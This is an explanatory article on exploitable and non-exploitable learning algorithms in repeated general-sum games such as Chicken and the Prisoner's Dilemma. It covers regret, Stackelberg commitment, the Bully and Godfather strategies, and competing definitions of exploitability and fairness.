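# Exploitable and non-exploitable learning in general-sum games

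## Repeated games, best responses and fair outcomes

A learning agent is exploitable when an opponent that knows how the agent adapts can profit from that adaptation at the agent's expense. Game theorists and computer scientists study the problem in repeated games, where the same players meet many times and can respond to each other's past actions. Software already makes many of the decisions in such repeated interactions. Hartline, in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), gives the example of sellers on Airbnb, eBay, Amazon and Google Ads, who all act through algorithms.

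The difficult cases are those where the parties' interests partly conflict and partly agree. If an agent refuses every compromise, both sides miss gains they could have had, but always accommodating the other side gives it an incentive to demand more.

### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

The simplest model has two players, Row and Column, who choose at the same moment. Row picks a row of a table and Column picks a column. The cell where the two choices meet holds Row's payoff, then Column's. Such a table is a payoff matrix. The game of Chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other and must decide at the last moment whether to swerve. DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021), in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, give it these payoffs:

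| | Column yields | Column insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 1 |
| **Row insists** | 1, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

In a zero-sum game, the two payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so one player's gain is always the other's loss. Chicken is a general-sum game, in which the total can vary. It is 1 if both drivers yield, 1.25 if exactly one does, and 0 if neither does. Both drivers want to avoid a crash, but each wants the other to yield.

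A player's best response is the choice that earns the most given what the other player does. Row's best response is to insist if Column yields, earning 1 instead of 0.5, and to yield if Column insists, earning 0.25 instead of 0. Players may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. If Column yields with probability p, Row expects 0.25 + 0.25p from yielding and p from insisting, so insisting is the best response whenever p is above one third.

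A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. Nash (1950) proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. Chicken has two equilibria without randising. In each, one player insists and the other yields, and either player would lower their own payoff by changing alone. The other two outcomes are not equilibria, because if both yield, either can raise their payoff from 0.5 to 1 by insisting, and if both insist, either can raise theirs from 0 to 0.25 by yielding. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each player yields with probability 1/3 and earns 1/3 on average.

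Nash added that each player has the same expected payoff in every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, but that this need not hold in other games. It fails in Chicken, where the player who insists earns four times as much as the player who yields. Advice to "play an equilibrium" therefore settles very little, because two players can agree to avoid a crash and still disagree about who should yield.

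The Prisoner's Dilemma has a different difficulty. Each player can cooperate or defect:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, Row earns 5 instead of 3 by defecting if Column cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if Column defects. The same holds for Column, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. Littman and Stone, in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, build a version of this game from an auction for two items, each worth $4 to each bidder, with bids from $1 to $3. If the bidders compete for different items, each wins one for $1 and makes a profit of $3. If one bidder competes for both items and the other for only one, the first expects a profit of $3.50 and the second $0.50. If both compete for both items, each expects $1.

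### Security values and the egalitarian solution

An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome would give one player more without giving the other less. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not Pareto efficient. But Pareto efficiency is a weak criterion, because it does not restrict how the players divide the gains. For example, the outcome in which Row earns 5 and Column earns 0 is Pareto efficient.

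Any acceptable deal must give each player at least its security value, the average payoff that the player can guarantee itself whatever the other does. In Chicken, yielding guarantees Row at least 0.25, while insisting guarantees only 0. Row cannot guarantee more by mixing the two actions, because if Column always insists and Row yields with probability q, Row expects 0.25q, which is largest when q is 1. Row's security value is therefore 0.25, and by symmetry so is Column's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's security value is 1, which defecting guarantees. Playing safe is not necessarily stable, however. If both players yield in Chicken, each earns 0.5 and has a reason to start insisting.

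In Chicken, both players can do better than mutual yielding by following a fair public coin. On heads Row yields and Column insists, and on tails they swap roles. Each then earns 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.625 on average. If each player tossed a private coin instead, they would crash in a quarter of the rounds and average only 0.4375. Players who meet repeatedly can also take turns without a coin.

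This pair of payoffs, 0.625 each, is the egalitarian solution of Chicken. If s₁ and s₂ are the security values, the egalitarian solution is the feasible pair of payoffs (u₁, u₂) that maximises

min(u₁ − s₁, u₂ − s₂),

the smaller of the two players' gains over what they could have secured alone. Here each gains 0.375. No arrangement gives both players more, because the payoffs in a round never total more than 1.25. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the egalitarian solution is plain mutual cooperation. It pays 3 each, whereas taking turns at defecting against a cooperator would average only 2.5.

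In *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games*, Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2019) use a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma to show why other targets are inadequate. Mutual cooperation gives each player 0.8, mutual defection gives each 0.3, and a lone defector gets 1.8. A lone cooperator gets 0.1 if it is Row and 0 if it is Column. The outcome with the largest total gives Row only 0.1, which is below its security value of 0.3, and the one-shot equilibrium gives both players 0.3. The egalitarian solution mixes the two outcomes in which only one player defects, and gives each player about 0.92. It is a convenient benchmark for an algorithm because it is unique and a player whose options improve never does worse under it.

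The egalitarian solution, which maximises the smaller of the two players' gains, is only one standard of fairness. Another is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the gains. The two agree in Chicken, but the egalitarian solution depends on comparing one player's payoffs with the other's. Doubling all of Row's payoffs would not change Row's preferences, but the egalitarian solution would then let Row insist in only a third of the rounds. Any claim that an opponent took "more than its fair share" therefore depends on the standard of fairness chosen.

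### Repetition and the threat of punishment

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a self-interested player has no incentive to cooperate. Repetition changes this, because a player can make its future behaviour depend on what the other does now. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Nash's comments on a draft of the report described a strategy now called "grim", which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for ever. Two players using it are in equilibrium, provided that the game has no known last round. If the last round is known, no threat can deter defection in it, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round in turn.

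The general result is the folk theorem. Munoz de Cote and Littman, in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, state the version for players who care about their average payoff over unlimited rounds. If the players can jointly achieve a pair of average payoffs that gives each more than its security value, some equilibrium of the repeated game produces that pair. The players follow an agreed pattern of actions, and if one departs from it, the other switches permanently to a strategy that limits the offender to its security value. The gain from a single deviation does not raise an average over unlimited rounds, but permanent punishment lowers it.

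Such threats also occur in practice. The rules of US spectrum auctions forbid bidders to negotiate openly, but Littman and Stone describe bidders signalling that they would retaliate in one market if a rival competed with them in another.

Punishment for ever is a blunt instrument, because a single defection, even a mistaken one, ends cooperation for good. DiGiovanni and Tewari, whose players remember only the last K rounds, define when K rounds of punishment are enough. Let u be the opponent's average payoff under the agreement, s its security value, and d the most it can gain in one round by deviating. The agreement is enforceable, with a safety margin ε greater than zero, if

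K·u ≥ K·s + d + ε.

The left side is what the opponent earns by keeping to the agreement for K rounds. The right side is what it gains from one deviation, plus what it earns in K rounds at its security value, plus the margin. For mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, u is 3, s is 1 and d is 5 − 3 = 2. One round of punishment exactly cancels the gain from deviating and leaves no margin, so it takes two rounds to make deviating a loss.

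In Chicken the coin-flip agreement needs no punishment, provided the other player keeps to it. A player whose turn it is to yield would drop from 0.25 to 0 by insisting, and one whose turn it is to insist would drop from 1 to 0.5 by yielding. The deviation gain d is therefore −0.25, and the inequality holds for every K. But an opponent may ignore the coin and insist in every round, waiting for Row to give in. Row's harshest reply is to insist as well, which holds the opponent to at most 0.25. While the opponent keeps insisting, Row earns 0 per round instead of the 0.25 it would get by yielding.

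An enforceable outcome also need not be fair. Suppose both players cooperate in half the rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, and Row defects while Column cooperates in the other half. Row averages 4 and Column 1.5. Column can still gain 2 by a well-timed defection, but each round of punishment now lowers its payoff by only 0.5, so Row needs five rounds of punishment instead of two. Row can enforce this arrangement if it has enough memory to punish for that long. The folk theorem therefore supports many outcomes, from even to nearly one-sided, and gives no way to choose among them.

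Littman and Stone's efficient algorithm finds one of these equilibria in repeated two-player games by constructing the threats directly. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium in every one-shot two-player game. Littman and Stone's method requires players to know the payoffs and be able to compute a plan before they start.

### Learning rules and regret

A learner may start with no plan for its opponent. A learning algorithm is a rule that takes the history of play and returns an action, or probabilities over actions. This is also the definition of a strategy in a repeated game, so choosing a learning algorithm means choosing a strategy for that game. One simple rule, "follow the leader", plays whichever action would have earned the most over all past rounds. In Chicken, a learner using it insists whenever the opponent has yielded in more than a third of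 the rounds so far.

The usual yardstick for such rules is regret, the gap between what the learner earned and what the best single action would have earned against the same sequence of opposing moves. Write uᵢ(a) for the payoff that action a would have brought in round i, and aᵢ for the action the learner took. After n rounds the regret per round is

(1/n) × [ maxₐ Σᵢ uᵢ(a) − Σᵢ uᵢ(aᵢ) ].

A no-regret learner is one for which this quantity falls to zero or below as n grows, whatever the opponent does. (A stricter measure, swap regret, also asks whether the learner should have replaced one of its actions by another wherever it used it.)

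Follow the leader does not qualify, and neither does any other rule without randomness. In Hartline's proof, an adversary predicts the learner's action in each round and gives that action a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1. The learner earns nothing, yet some action would have earned at least half the maximum. The exponential weights algorithm avoids this problem by randomising. It plays each action with a probability proportional to (1 + η) raised to the power of that action's total past payoff, where η is a small learning rate. With k actions, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a suitable η, its expected regret per round over n rounds is at most 2√(ln k / n). For the two actions of Chicken and 10,000 rounds, this bound is less than 0.017.

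The guarantee holds for every sequence of payoffs, but its benchmark takes the opponent's moves as given and measures only how much better the learner could have done against them. Suppose Column insists in every round of Chicken and Row soon settles on yielding. Row's regret tends to zero because yielding was the best fixed reply, but its payoff tends to 0.25, the lowest it gets in any equilibrium of the game. The benchmark does not account for whether Column would have kept insisting if Row had been less willing to yield.

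Regret can also be high for strategies that work well. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Two players who use it cooperate throughout and earn 3 per round. Constant defection against the same cooperative moves would have earned 5 per round, so each player has a regret of 2 per round that never shrinks. But a player who actually defected every round would have earned 5 only once and 1 in each later round, because tit-for-tat would have defected in return. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) criticise the standard definition of regret on these grounds in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*. They also note that when both players drive standard regret to zero in this game, their average play ends up at mutual defection.

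Ordinary regret suits a learner whose actions don't affect its environment, such as one responding to the weather or trading in a very large market. In a two-player game, the opponent can respond to the learner's moves. It may also know the learning rule, either from reading the learner's code or from working it out from earlier play. It can then predict how the learner will react to anything it does, and choose its own behaviour accordingly.

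## How a committed opponent profits from a best-response learner

The simplest way to profit from a predictable learner is to make a demand and stick to it. The argument that this works has four premises:

1. The learner comes to play a best response to any behaviour that stays the same for long enough.
2. The opponent knows this, or can find it out.
3. The opponent can keep to its demand until the learner has adapted.
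4. The best response to the demand leaves the learner with less than a fair share.

If all four hold, the opponent ends up with more than a fair share because the learner tries to maximise its own payoff.

Suppose Row plays Chicken by the "follow the leader" rule and Column has yielded in 50 of the first 100 rounds. Column now starts to insist in every round. Row keeps insisting as long as Column has yielded in more than a third of all rounds, so the two crash for 50 rounds and earn nothing. After that, Row yields and earns 0.25 per round while Column earns 1. The egalitarian solution would have given each of them 0.625 per round, so Column falls 31.25 behind it during the crashes but makes up the loss within the next 84 rounds. Over the first 1,000 rounds after Column starts insisting, Column earns 950 and Row 237.5, compared with 625 each under the egalitarian solution.

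A no-regret learner also gives way, and its regret guarantee limits how long this can take. While Column insists, each round in which Row also insists adds 0.25 to Row's total regret. Over 10,000 rounds, exponential weights keeps expected regret below 0.017 per round, so on average Row insists in fewer than 7% of the rounds and Column earns more than 0.93 per round. A tighter regret bound would make Row give way sooner.

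### Commitment and the Stackelberg value

A player commits when it fixes its strategy in advance and the other player takes that strategy as given when choosing its own. The player that commits is called the leader, and the other is the follower. In the 1930s, the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described the advantage of leading when two firms choose how much to produce.

The Stackelberg value is the most that a leader can earn by committing to one strategy, which may be random. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, define it as the solution of an optimisation problem. If u(x, y) is the leader's payoff when it plays x and the follower plays y, the Stackelberg value is

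max u(x, y), over all x and all y that are best responses to x.

If the follower has several best responses to x, the definition assumes that the follower plays the one that is best for the leader. An actual learner may break ties differently, but the leader can usually avoid a tie by changing x slightly.

In Chicken, suppose Column is the leader and yields with probability p. If p is below one third, Row's best response is to yield, and Column earns 0.5p + (1 − p) = 1 − 0.5p, which reaches its maximum of 1 at p = 0. If p is above one third, Row insists and Column earns 0.25p, which is at most 0.25. Column's Stackelberg value is therefore 1, which it gets by always insisting. Row then gets 0.25, its security value.

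In some games, a leader can help the follower. Powers and Shoham, in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, give this example:

| | Column left | Column right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Row down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Row earns 1 more by playing down, whatever Column does. But Column's best response to down is left, which gives Row 2 and Column 1. If Row always plays up instead, Column learns to play right, and the payoffs rise to 3 for Row and 2 for Column. Row can do even better by randomising. Right remains Column's best response as long as Row plays up in more than a third of the rounds, so Row can play down in almost two thirds of them and earn nearly 3.67. Column's payoff then falls to about 0.67, which is its security value, the most it can guarantee itself whatever Row does.

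In the Prisoner's Dilemma, committing to a fixed strategy gains nothing. The follower's best response to any fixed strategy is to defect, so the Stackelberg value is 1, the payoff from mutual defection. A leader can do better by committing to a rule that reacts to the follower's moves. *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns, 2024) studies leaders that announce such a rule and followers that choose the best reply to it over the whole game. The leader can threaten to hold the follower to its security value of 1 unless it follows a plan that gives it barely more. For example, both players cooperate in a third of the rounds, and in the rest the leader defects while the follower cooperates. The leader then averages about 4.33 and the follower about 1. The leader schedules the follower's worst rounds first and its best ones last, so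 the follower always has a reason to continue.

### Bully and Godfather

In 2001, Littman and Stone tested both kinds of leader against learning algorithms. Their first leader, Bully, works out the follower's best response to each action Bully could take, then always plays the action that gives Bully the highest payoff given that response. In Chicken, that action is refusing to yield.

The second leader strategy, Godfather, makes an offer backed by a threat. It chooses a pair of actions that gives both players more than their security values, and starts by playing its half of the pair. It plays that half again after any round in which the opponent played the other half. After any other round, it plays a strategy that holds the opponent to its security value. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this rule is tit-for-tat.

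The followers used Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that keeps an estimate of the long-run payoff of each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. One version had no memory of earlier rounds, while the other kept a separate set of estimates for each action it could have taken in the previous round. Both explored by choosing at random in a tenth of the rounds, and gave a payoff one round later 0.9 times the weight of an immediate one. Each pairing played 30,000 rounds, and Littman and Stone averaged the payoffs from the last 5,000 rounds over 100 runs.

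In their Chicken game, players earn 3 each if both yield and 1 each if both insist. If only one insists, that player earns 3.5 and the other earns 1.5. Their Prisoner's Dilemma has the same payoffs as the one above. In a third game, Assurance, two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, a lone defector earns 2 and a lone cooperator earns 0, so each player wants to match the other. The table shows what three kinds of opponent earned per round against each learner.

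| Game | Learner | Opponent: an identical learner | Opponent: Bully | Opponent: Godfather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | without memory | 2.452 | 3.375 | 2.849 |
| Chicken | with memory | 2.868 | 3.374 | 2.948 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | without memory | 1.179 | 1.202 | 1.383 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | with memory | 1.204 | 1.198 | 2.947 |
| Assurance | without memory | 1.431 | 2.850 | 1.387 |
| Assurance | with memory | 1.662 | 2.850 | 2.805 |

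Bully's result in Chicken is what one would expect if the learners yielded whenever they weren't choosing randomly. Half of a learner's random choices are to insist, so it would insist in 5% of the rounds. Bully would then earn 0.95 × 3.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.375, and the learner would earn 1.475, slightly less than its security value of 1.5.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Bully defects and the learners do too, so both players earn little. Godfather does far better against the learner with memory. It brings that learner close to full cooperation, and each player earns about 2.95. The learner can connect Godfather's move with its own previous one, and with its weighting of future payoffs, constant cooperation is worth 30 in total, compared with about 26 for alternating between defection and cooperation and 14 for constant defection. The learner without memory cannot make this connection, and Godfather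 only sometimes draws it into cooperating.

In Assurance, a learner benefits from playing against Bully. Bully's best fixed action is to cooperate, and both learners come to cooperate too. A learner earns about 2.95 against Bully, slightly more than Bully itself earns. Two learners without memory average only 1.431 against each other, because they often get stuck on mutual defection.

Leading can therefore exploit a learner or help it, depending on what the leader demands. In Chicken, against the learner with memory, Bully earned 0.43 more per round than Godfather, but the learner earned about 1.47 less. A leader can also earn many times what it would earn by learning. Bajaj, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games*, compared the most a player could earn by abandoning a learning algorithm with its payoff from following it. They proved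 that the ratio of the two has no upper bound across games for fictitious play and regret matching, two popular algorithms.

### What the opponent needs to know

In Chicken, Column needs to know very little, because it can insist for a while and see whether Row starts to yield. In larger games, the best demand depends on the learner's payoffs, which the opponent may not know.

A learner can sometimes use the opponent's ignorance of its payoffs to protect itself. Zhang and colleagues constructed two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever algorithm the opponent uses, some no-regret learner keeps the opponent below its Stackelberg value by a constant amount per round in one of the two games. A no-regret learner can still make a limited number of bad choices, and it can use them to hide its preferences.

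This protection depends on the opponent not knowing how the learner updates its strategy. Zhang and colleagues also studied learners with more predictable updates, such as a learner with two actions that improves its payoff at every step. Most existing no-regret algorithms behave similarly. Against such a learner, the opponent can experiment for a small share of the game to estimate which response each of its strategies produces. It then commits to a strategy that produces the response it wants, with some margin for error.

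Economists call this kind of leading strategic teaching. Schipper (2021), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, gives an example based on two firms that choose how much to produce:

| | Column: low output | Column: normal output |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: normal output** | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| **Row: high output** | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

Normal output is better for Row whatever Column does, and if both firms learn, each ends up earning 13. But if Row always chooses high output, Column's best response is low output, and Row earns 15 while Column earns 7.

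Column cannot avoid this by switching to a better rule of the usual kind, which uses Column's own payoffs and Row's actions but not Row's payoffs. Consider a second game in which Column's payoffs are the same but high output is Row's best choice. A rule that finds the equilibrium of every game must choose low output in this second game. If Row behaves in the first game as it would in the second, the rule receives the same information and chooses low output in the first game too. Schipper proved that a teacher can use this method to secure at least its Stackelberg payoff, averaged over all two-player games that have an equilibrium without randomising. If the learner has a short memory and its rule does not change over time, the teacher does not need to know the learner's payoffs at the start, because it can infer the learner's best responses from early play before it begins to teach.

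People do this without knowing which algorithm they face. In *Rage against the machines*, an internet experiment by Duersch, Kolb and colleagues, participants played a similar market game against computers running various standard learning rules. Participants often tried to teach their opponents, and every rule except imitation could be exploited. An imitator copies successful actions instead of best-responding to them. In Chicken, a player that copied whichever action earned more in the last round would respond to successful insisting by insisting too.

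Teaching also helps explain how people play against each other. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2000), in *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*, started from a model in which everyone adapts to past experience. They added players who anticipate that others are learning and choose their actions partly to influence those learners. The extended model described and predicted behaviour better than the purely adaptive one.

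A committed player can sometimes earn more by repeating a cycle of actions than by holding to a fixed demand. *Strategic control of myopic best reply in repeated games* (Schipper, 2011) shows this for one version of the market game, against a learner that best-responds to the previous round.

### Is the commitment credible?

Insisting in Chicken benefits Column only if Row eventually yields. If Row never yielded, Column would get 0 per round and do better by yielding, which gives 0.25. So a Row player willing to hold out might make Column back down.

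A best-response learner may keep insisting for a while because of Column's past behaviour, but it doesn't consider that resistance could change what Column does next. Column can therefore predict how long it will have to wait, which was 50 rounds in the example above. If Column gives each round δ times the weight of the one before, waiting is better than the egalitarian solution when δ⁵⁰ is greater than 0.625, or δ is above about 0.991. An impatient Column, or one that expects a short game, should not make the demand.

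Even opponents that reason about Column's motives may give in. Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, analysed a long-lived player that faces a series of opponents, each of which plays once after observing all earlier rounds. The opponents think it possible that the long-lived player is of a type that always plays the fixed action to which it would most like to commit. However small this probability is, a sufficiently patient player earns close to its Stackelberg payoff or more in every equilibrium. ("Stackelberg payoff" here refers to commitments without randomisation.)

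For example, suppose the opponents in Chicken initially think there is a 1% chance that Column is the stubborn type. An opponent insists only if it thinks the probability that Column will insist is at most two thirds. If Column then insists too, they crash, and by Bayes' rule the probability that Column is the stubborn type rises by a factor of at least 1.5. After 11 crashes, this probability is above 86%, so all later opponents yield. An ordinary Column can thus get the stubborn type's payoff by copying its behaviour, and will crash at most 11 times.

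These opponents play only once, so they have no reason to accept a crash now for a better deal later. A Row that keeps playing does have such a reason, so the result does not show that every rational player would give in. The result applies more closely to learners that ignore their influence on the opponent. Schipper points out that such a learner resembles the short-lived players in Fudenberg and Levine's model, even though it keeps playing.

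A cautious opponent can also limit its risk by holding to its demand only for a trial period. Powers and Shoham describe an algorithm that starts with a variant of Bully, keeps using it if it earns the expected amount, and otherwise may switch to best-responding. But a learner that knew about the trial period could refuse to give in until the trial ended. In Powers and Shoham's experiments, Godfather's stubbornness helped it in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Hawk-Dove, a game similar to Chicken. Godfather sent a clearer signal than their more flexible algorithm and waited longer for the opponent to adapt. It did badly in games where it had to adapt to the other player.

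### When two bullies meet

Bully is designed for an opponent that adapts. If two Bullies play Littman and Stone's version of Chicken, neither ever yields and each earns 1 per round, although either could get 1.5 by yielding. Two Godfathers would cooperate and earn 3 each.

The choice between leading and following is itself a game of Chicken. With the original payoffs, a bully earns 1 against a follower and 0 against another bully. A follower earns 0.25 against a bully. If two followers are equally likely to settle on either equilibrium, each expects 0.625. So if a share q of the other players are followers, a bully expects q and a follower expects 0.25 + 0.375q. The bully has the higher expected payoff if q is above 0.4, and the incentive to deploy one grows as simple best-response learners become more common.

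This gives a learner a reason to delay adapting, in the hope that the other player adapts first. Littman and Stone describe an incentive to "act stupid" in Chicken, because an opponent that believes a player will never back down will eventually yield. But if both players delay, they keep crashing. Littman and Stone add that a player may benefit from convincing a leader that it cannot learn from threats, since threatening it would then be pointless.

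### Is the learner wronged?

One could object that none of this is exploitation, since the learner makes no mistake by yielding, which is the best response to an opponent that always insists. If Column would have insisted whatever Row did, for example because its steering is jammed, Row has lost nothing by adapting.

If Column instead insists because it expects Row to yield, Row's way of learning helps cause the demand, and Column might never have made it if Row were known to hold out. Ordinary regret doesn't count this loss because it takes Column's moves as given. Liu and colleagues propose an alternative, Repeated Policy Regret, which compares the learner's result with what another strategy would have earned, including the opponent's reactions to that strategy. But it still takes the opponent's strategy as given. Bully's strategy is to insist regardless of what has happened, so yielding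 to it leaves no regret by this measure either.

To detect the loss, we have to ask which strategy the opponent would have chosen against a different learner. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari) therefore defines a learner as non-exploitable if the opponent has no incentive to use an algorithm against which the learner cannot earn more than some fair value. By this definition, a learner that yields to every Column in Chicken is exploitable, even though yielding is its best response each time.

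Refusing to yield also loses Row 0.25 per round if Column's steering really is jammed. Row cannot tell from Column's actions alone whether the steering is jammed or Column is waiting for Row to give in, because Column insists in every round either way.

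## What counts as exploitation

In a two-player zero-sum game, each player has a game value, which is the payoff it can secure against any opponent and the most it can get against a good one. Its security value, its Stackelberg value and its payoff in the egalitarian solution all equal this game value. In general-sum games, the three can differ. For Column in Chicken, they are 0.25, 1 and 0.625. Researchers have based different definitions of exploitation on these benchmarks, and a learner can be exploitable under one definition but not under another.

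### Exploitability in zero-sum games

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, define the exploitability of a strategy x as

max u₂(x, y) − v₂, over all opposing strategies y,

where u₂ is the opponent's payoff and v₂ is the opponent's game value. It is the amount that a best-responding opponent wins beyond what it could have secured anyway.

For example, suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors scores 1 and a loss scores -1, so the game value is 0. If a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the opponent's best response is to always play paper. Paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so the first player's strategy has an exploitability of 0.25. Choosing each action a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

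*Approximate exploitability* (2020) instead measures the player's loss by subtracting the player's worst-case payoff from its game value. The worst case here is −0.25, so the answer is again 0.25. The two calculations always agree in a zero-sum game because the opponent's gain equals the player's loss.

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability, so it never loses on average, even to an opponent that knows it. If there are several equilibria, it doesn't matter which one a player picks. *Student of Games* (2021), a paper on a general game-playing algorithm, points out that one player's half of one equilibrium and the other player's half of another still form an equilibrium. This isn't true in Chicken, a general-sum game, where two players who each play their half of the equilibrium they prefer will crash.

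An agent can also use exploitability to limit its risk. An equilibrium strategy earns less than it could against weak opponents, so Li and Huang's agent departs from it when it detects a weakness. The agent computes each new strategy's exploitability before playing it and discards any above a fixed limit. A wrong model of the opponent can therefore reduce the agent's profit but cannot expose it to an average loss above the limit. In a small poker game called Leduc hold'em, the agent kept its exploitability to 0.15, while mixing the equilibrium with a best response to the same opponent model gave an exploitability of 2.04.

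### When the opponent's gain is not the learner's loss

In Chicken, the two calculations give different results. If Row always yields, Column's best response is to insist, which earns Column 0.75 more than its security value. But Row still gets its own security value of 0.25, so Row's shortfall is zero.

If Row always insists, the results are reversed. Column's best response is to yield, which gives it only its security value, so it gains nothing. But Row's worst case is a crash, which gives Row 0.25 less than its security value. An opponent that causes the crash earns nothing either. In a general-sum game, the opponent that profits most from a learner need not be the one that harms it most.

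One could instead measure how far the players are from equilibrium. *Exploitability Minimization in Games and Beyond* (Goktas and Greenwald, 2022) adds up what each player could gain by changing only its own strategy. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software framework for reinforcement learning in games, calls this sum NashConv and gives a formula for exploitability only in two-player games with a constant total payoff. NashConv is zero exactly when the players are in a Nash equilibrium, so it is zero when Row yields to an insistent Column. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is zero for mutual defection and 4 for mutual cooperation, since each cooperator could gain 2 by defecting. Training agents to minimise NashConv would therefore push them away from cooperation.

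*Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) reports exploitability for zero-sum games, but for general-sum games it reports the player's own payoff against an opponent that best-responds. In Chicken, this payoff is 1 for always insisting and 0.25 for always yielding. The Stackelberg strategy scores highest by definition, so the measure favours bullying, and it assumes that the opponent will give in.

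### Safety

A learner is safe if its average payoff does not end up below its security value, whatever the opponent does. Safety alone is easy to achieve, because the learner can play its maximin strategy, which guarantees the security value, in every round, such as by always yielding in Chicken.

No-regret learners are also safe in the long run. If Column yields in a share p of the rounds, Row would have averaged 0.25 + 0.25p by always yielding, which is at least 0.25. A no-regret learner does about as well as the best fixed action, so it averages at least about 0.25. The same reasoning applies in every game, because the maximin strategy would have earned at least the security value against the opponent's actual moves, and at least one of the actions it mixes would have done at least as well.

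Safety limits the damage to the learner but not the opponent's profit. Row can earn 0.25 forever while Column earns 1, and still be safe.

### Non-manipulability

A learner is non-manipulable if no opponent can earn lastingly more than its Stackelberg value against it. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, make this precise by considering every average pattern of joint play that an opponent could bring about against the learner. They call this set the learner's menu. The learner is non-manipulable if

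(the opponent's highest payoff on the menu) ≤ (the opponent's Stackelberg value)

for every payoff function that the opponent might have.

The Stackelberg value is a natural limit because an opponent can earn it against any no-regret learner by repeating its best commitment every round. A learner is non-manipulable if the opponent cannot gain more in the long run by varying its play. No-swap-regret learners have this property, but many ordinary no-regret learners do not.

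The requirement covers every possible payoff function because the learner may not know what the opponent wants. Suppose Row always yields. A Column with the usual payoffs can't earn more than its Stackelberg value of 1, because that is the highest payoff in the table. But suppose Column instead earns 1 if both players yield and 0 otherwise. Against a best-responding Row, this Column can yield in at most a third of the rounds before Row starts to insist, so its Stackelberg value is 1/3. Against a Row that always yields, it can earn 1, so always yielding is manipulable.

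In Chicken, non-manipulability does not protect Row from bullying, because it limits Column only to its Stackelberg value, which is what a successful bully earns. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same limit rules out mutual cooperation, because the opponent's Stackelberg value is 1 and mutual cooperation gives the opponent 3. Tit-for-tat counts as manipulable because an opponent can earn 3 by cooperating with it, even though tit-for-tat also earns 3.

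### The incentive definition

DiGiovanni and Tewari's definition in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* concerns whether an opponent has a reason to choose an unfair strategy. It applies to opponents with bounded memory, whose choices depend only on the last K rounds and on public random signals, under a rule that never changes. (The rule must also give every action some probability, however small.) For such an opponent, let

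- B be the highest average payoff that the learner could earn against it;
- M be the opponent's average payoff if the learner plays its maximin strategy;
- E be the opponent's payoff in the egalitarian solution, or in the nearest version of it that the learner can enforce;
- V be the payoff that the learner's user regards as fair, and η a margin of error.

The learner is (V, η)-non-exploitable if, whenever both

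B < V − η and M > E,

the opponent's regret relative to E + c grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds T, for every c > 0. Regret here means T(E + c) minus the opponent's total payoff.

The first condition covers opponents that deny the learner a fair payoff whatever the learner does. The second covers those that would profit if the learner played safe. If an opponent meets both conditions, its long-run average payoff must be at most E.

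In Chicken, suppose V and E are both 0.625 and Column always insists. Row can earn at most 0.25, and Column would earn 1 if Row yielded, so both conditions hold for any η below 0.375. A Row that learns to yield fails the test because Column averages 1. A Row that follows a fair coin and yields in half the rounds passes because Column averages only 0.5, but Row's regret is (0.125 + c)T.

In that case, Row earns only 0.125 per round, half its security value. No learner that meets the definition can avoid such a loss in Chicken. Column's average payoff equals the share of rounds in which Row yields, so the definition lets Row yield in at most 62.5% of them. Row then averages at most about 0.156, below the 0.25 that safety requires. DiGiovanni and Tewari deal with this conflict by excluding from their safety guarantee any opponent that would earn more than its egalitarian payoff against the maximin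 strategy.

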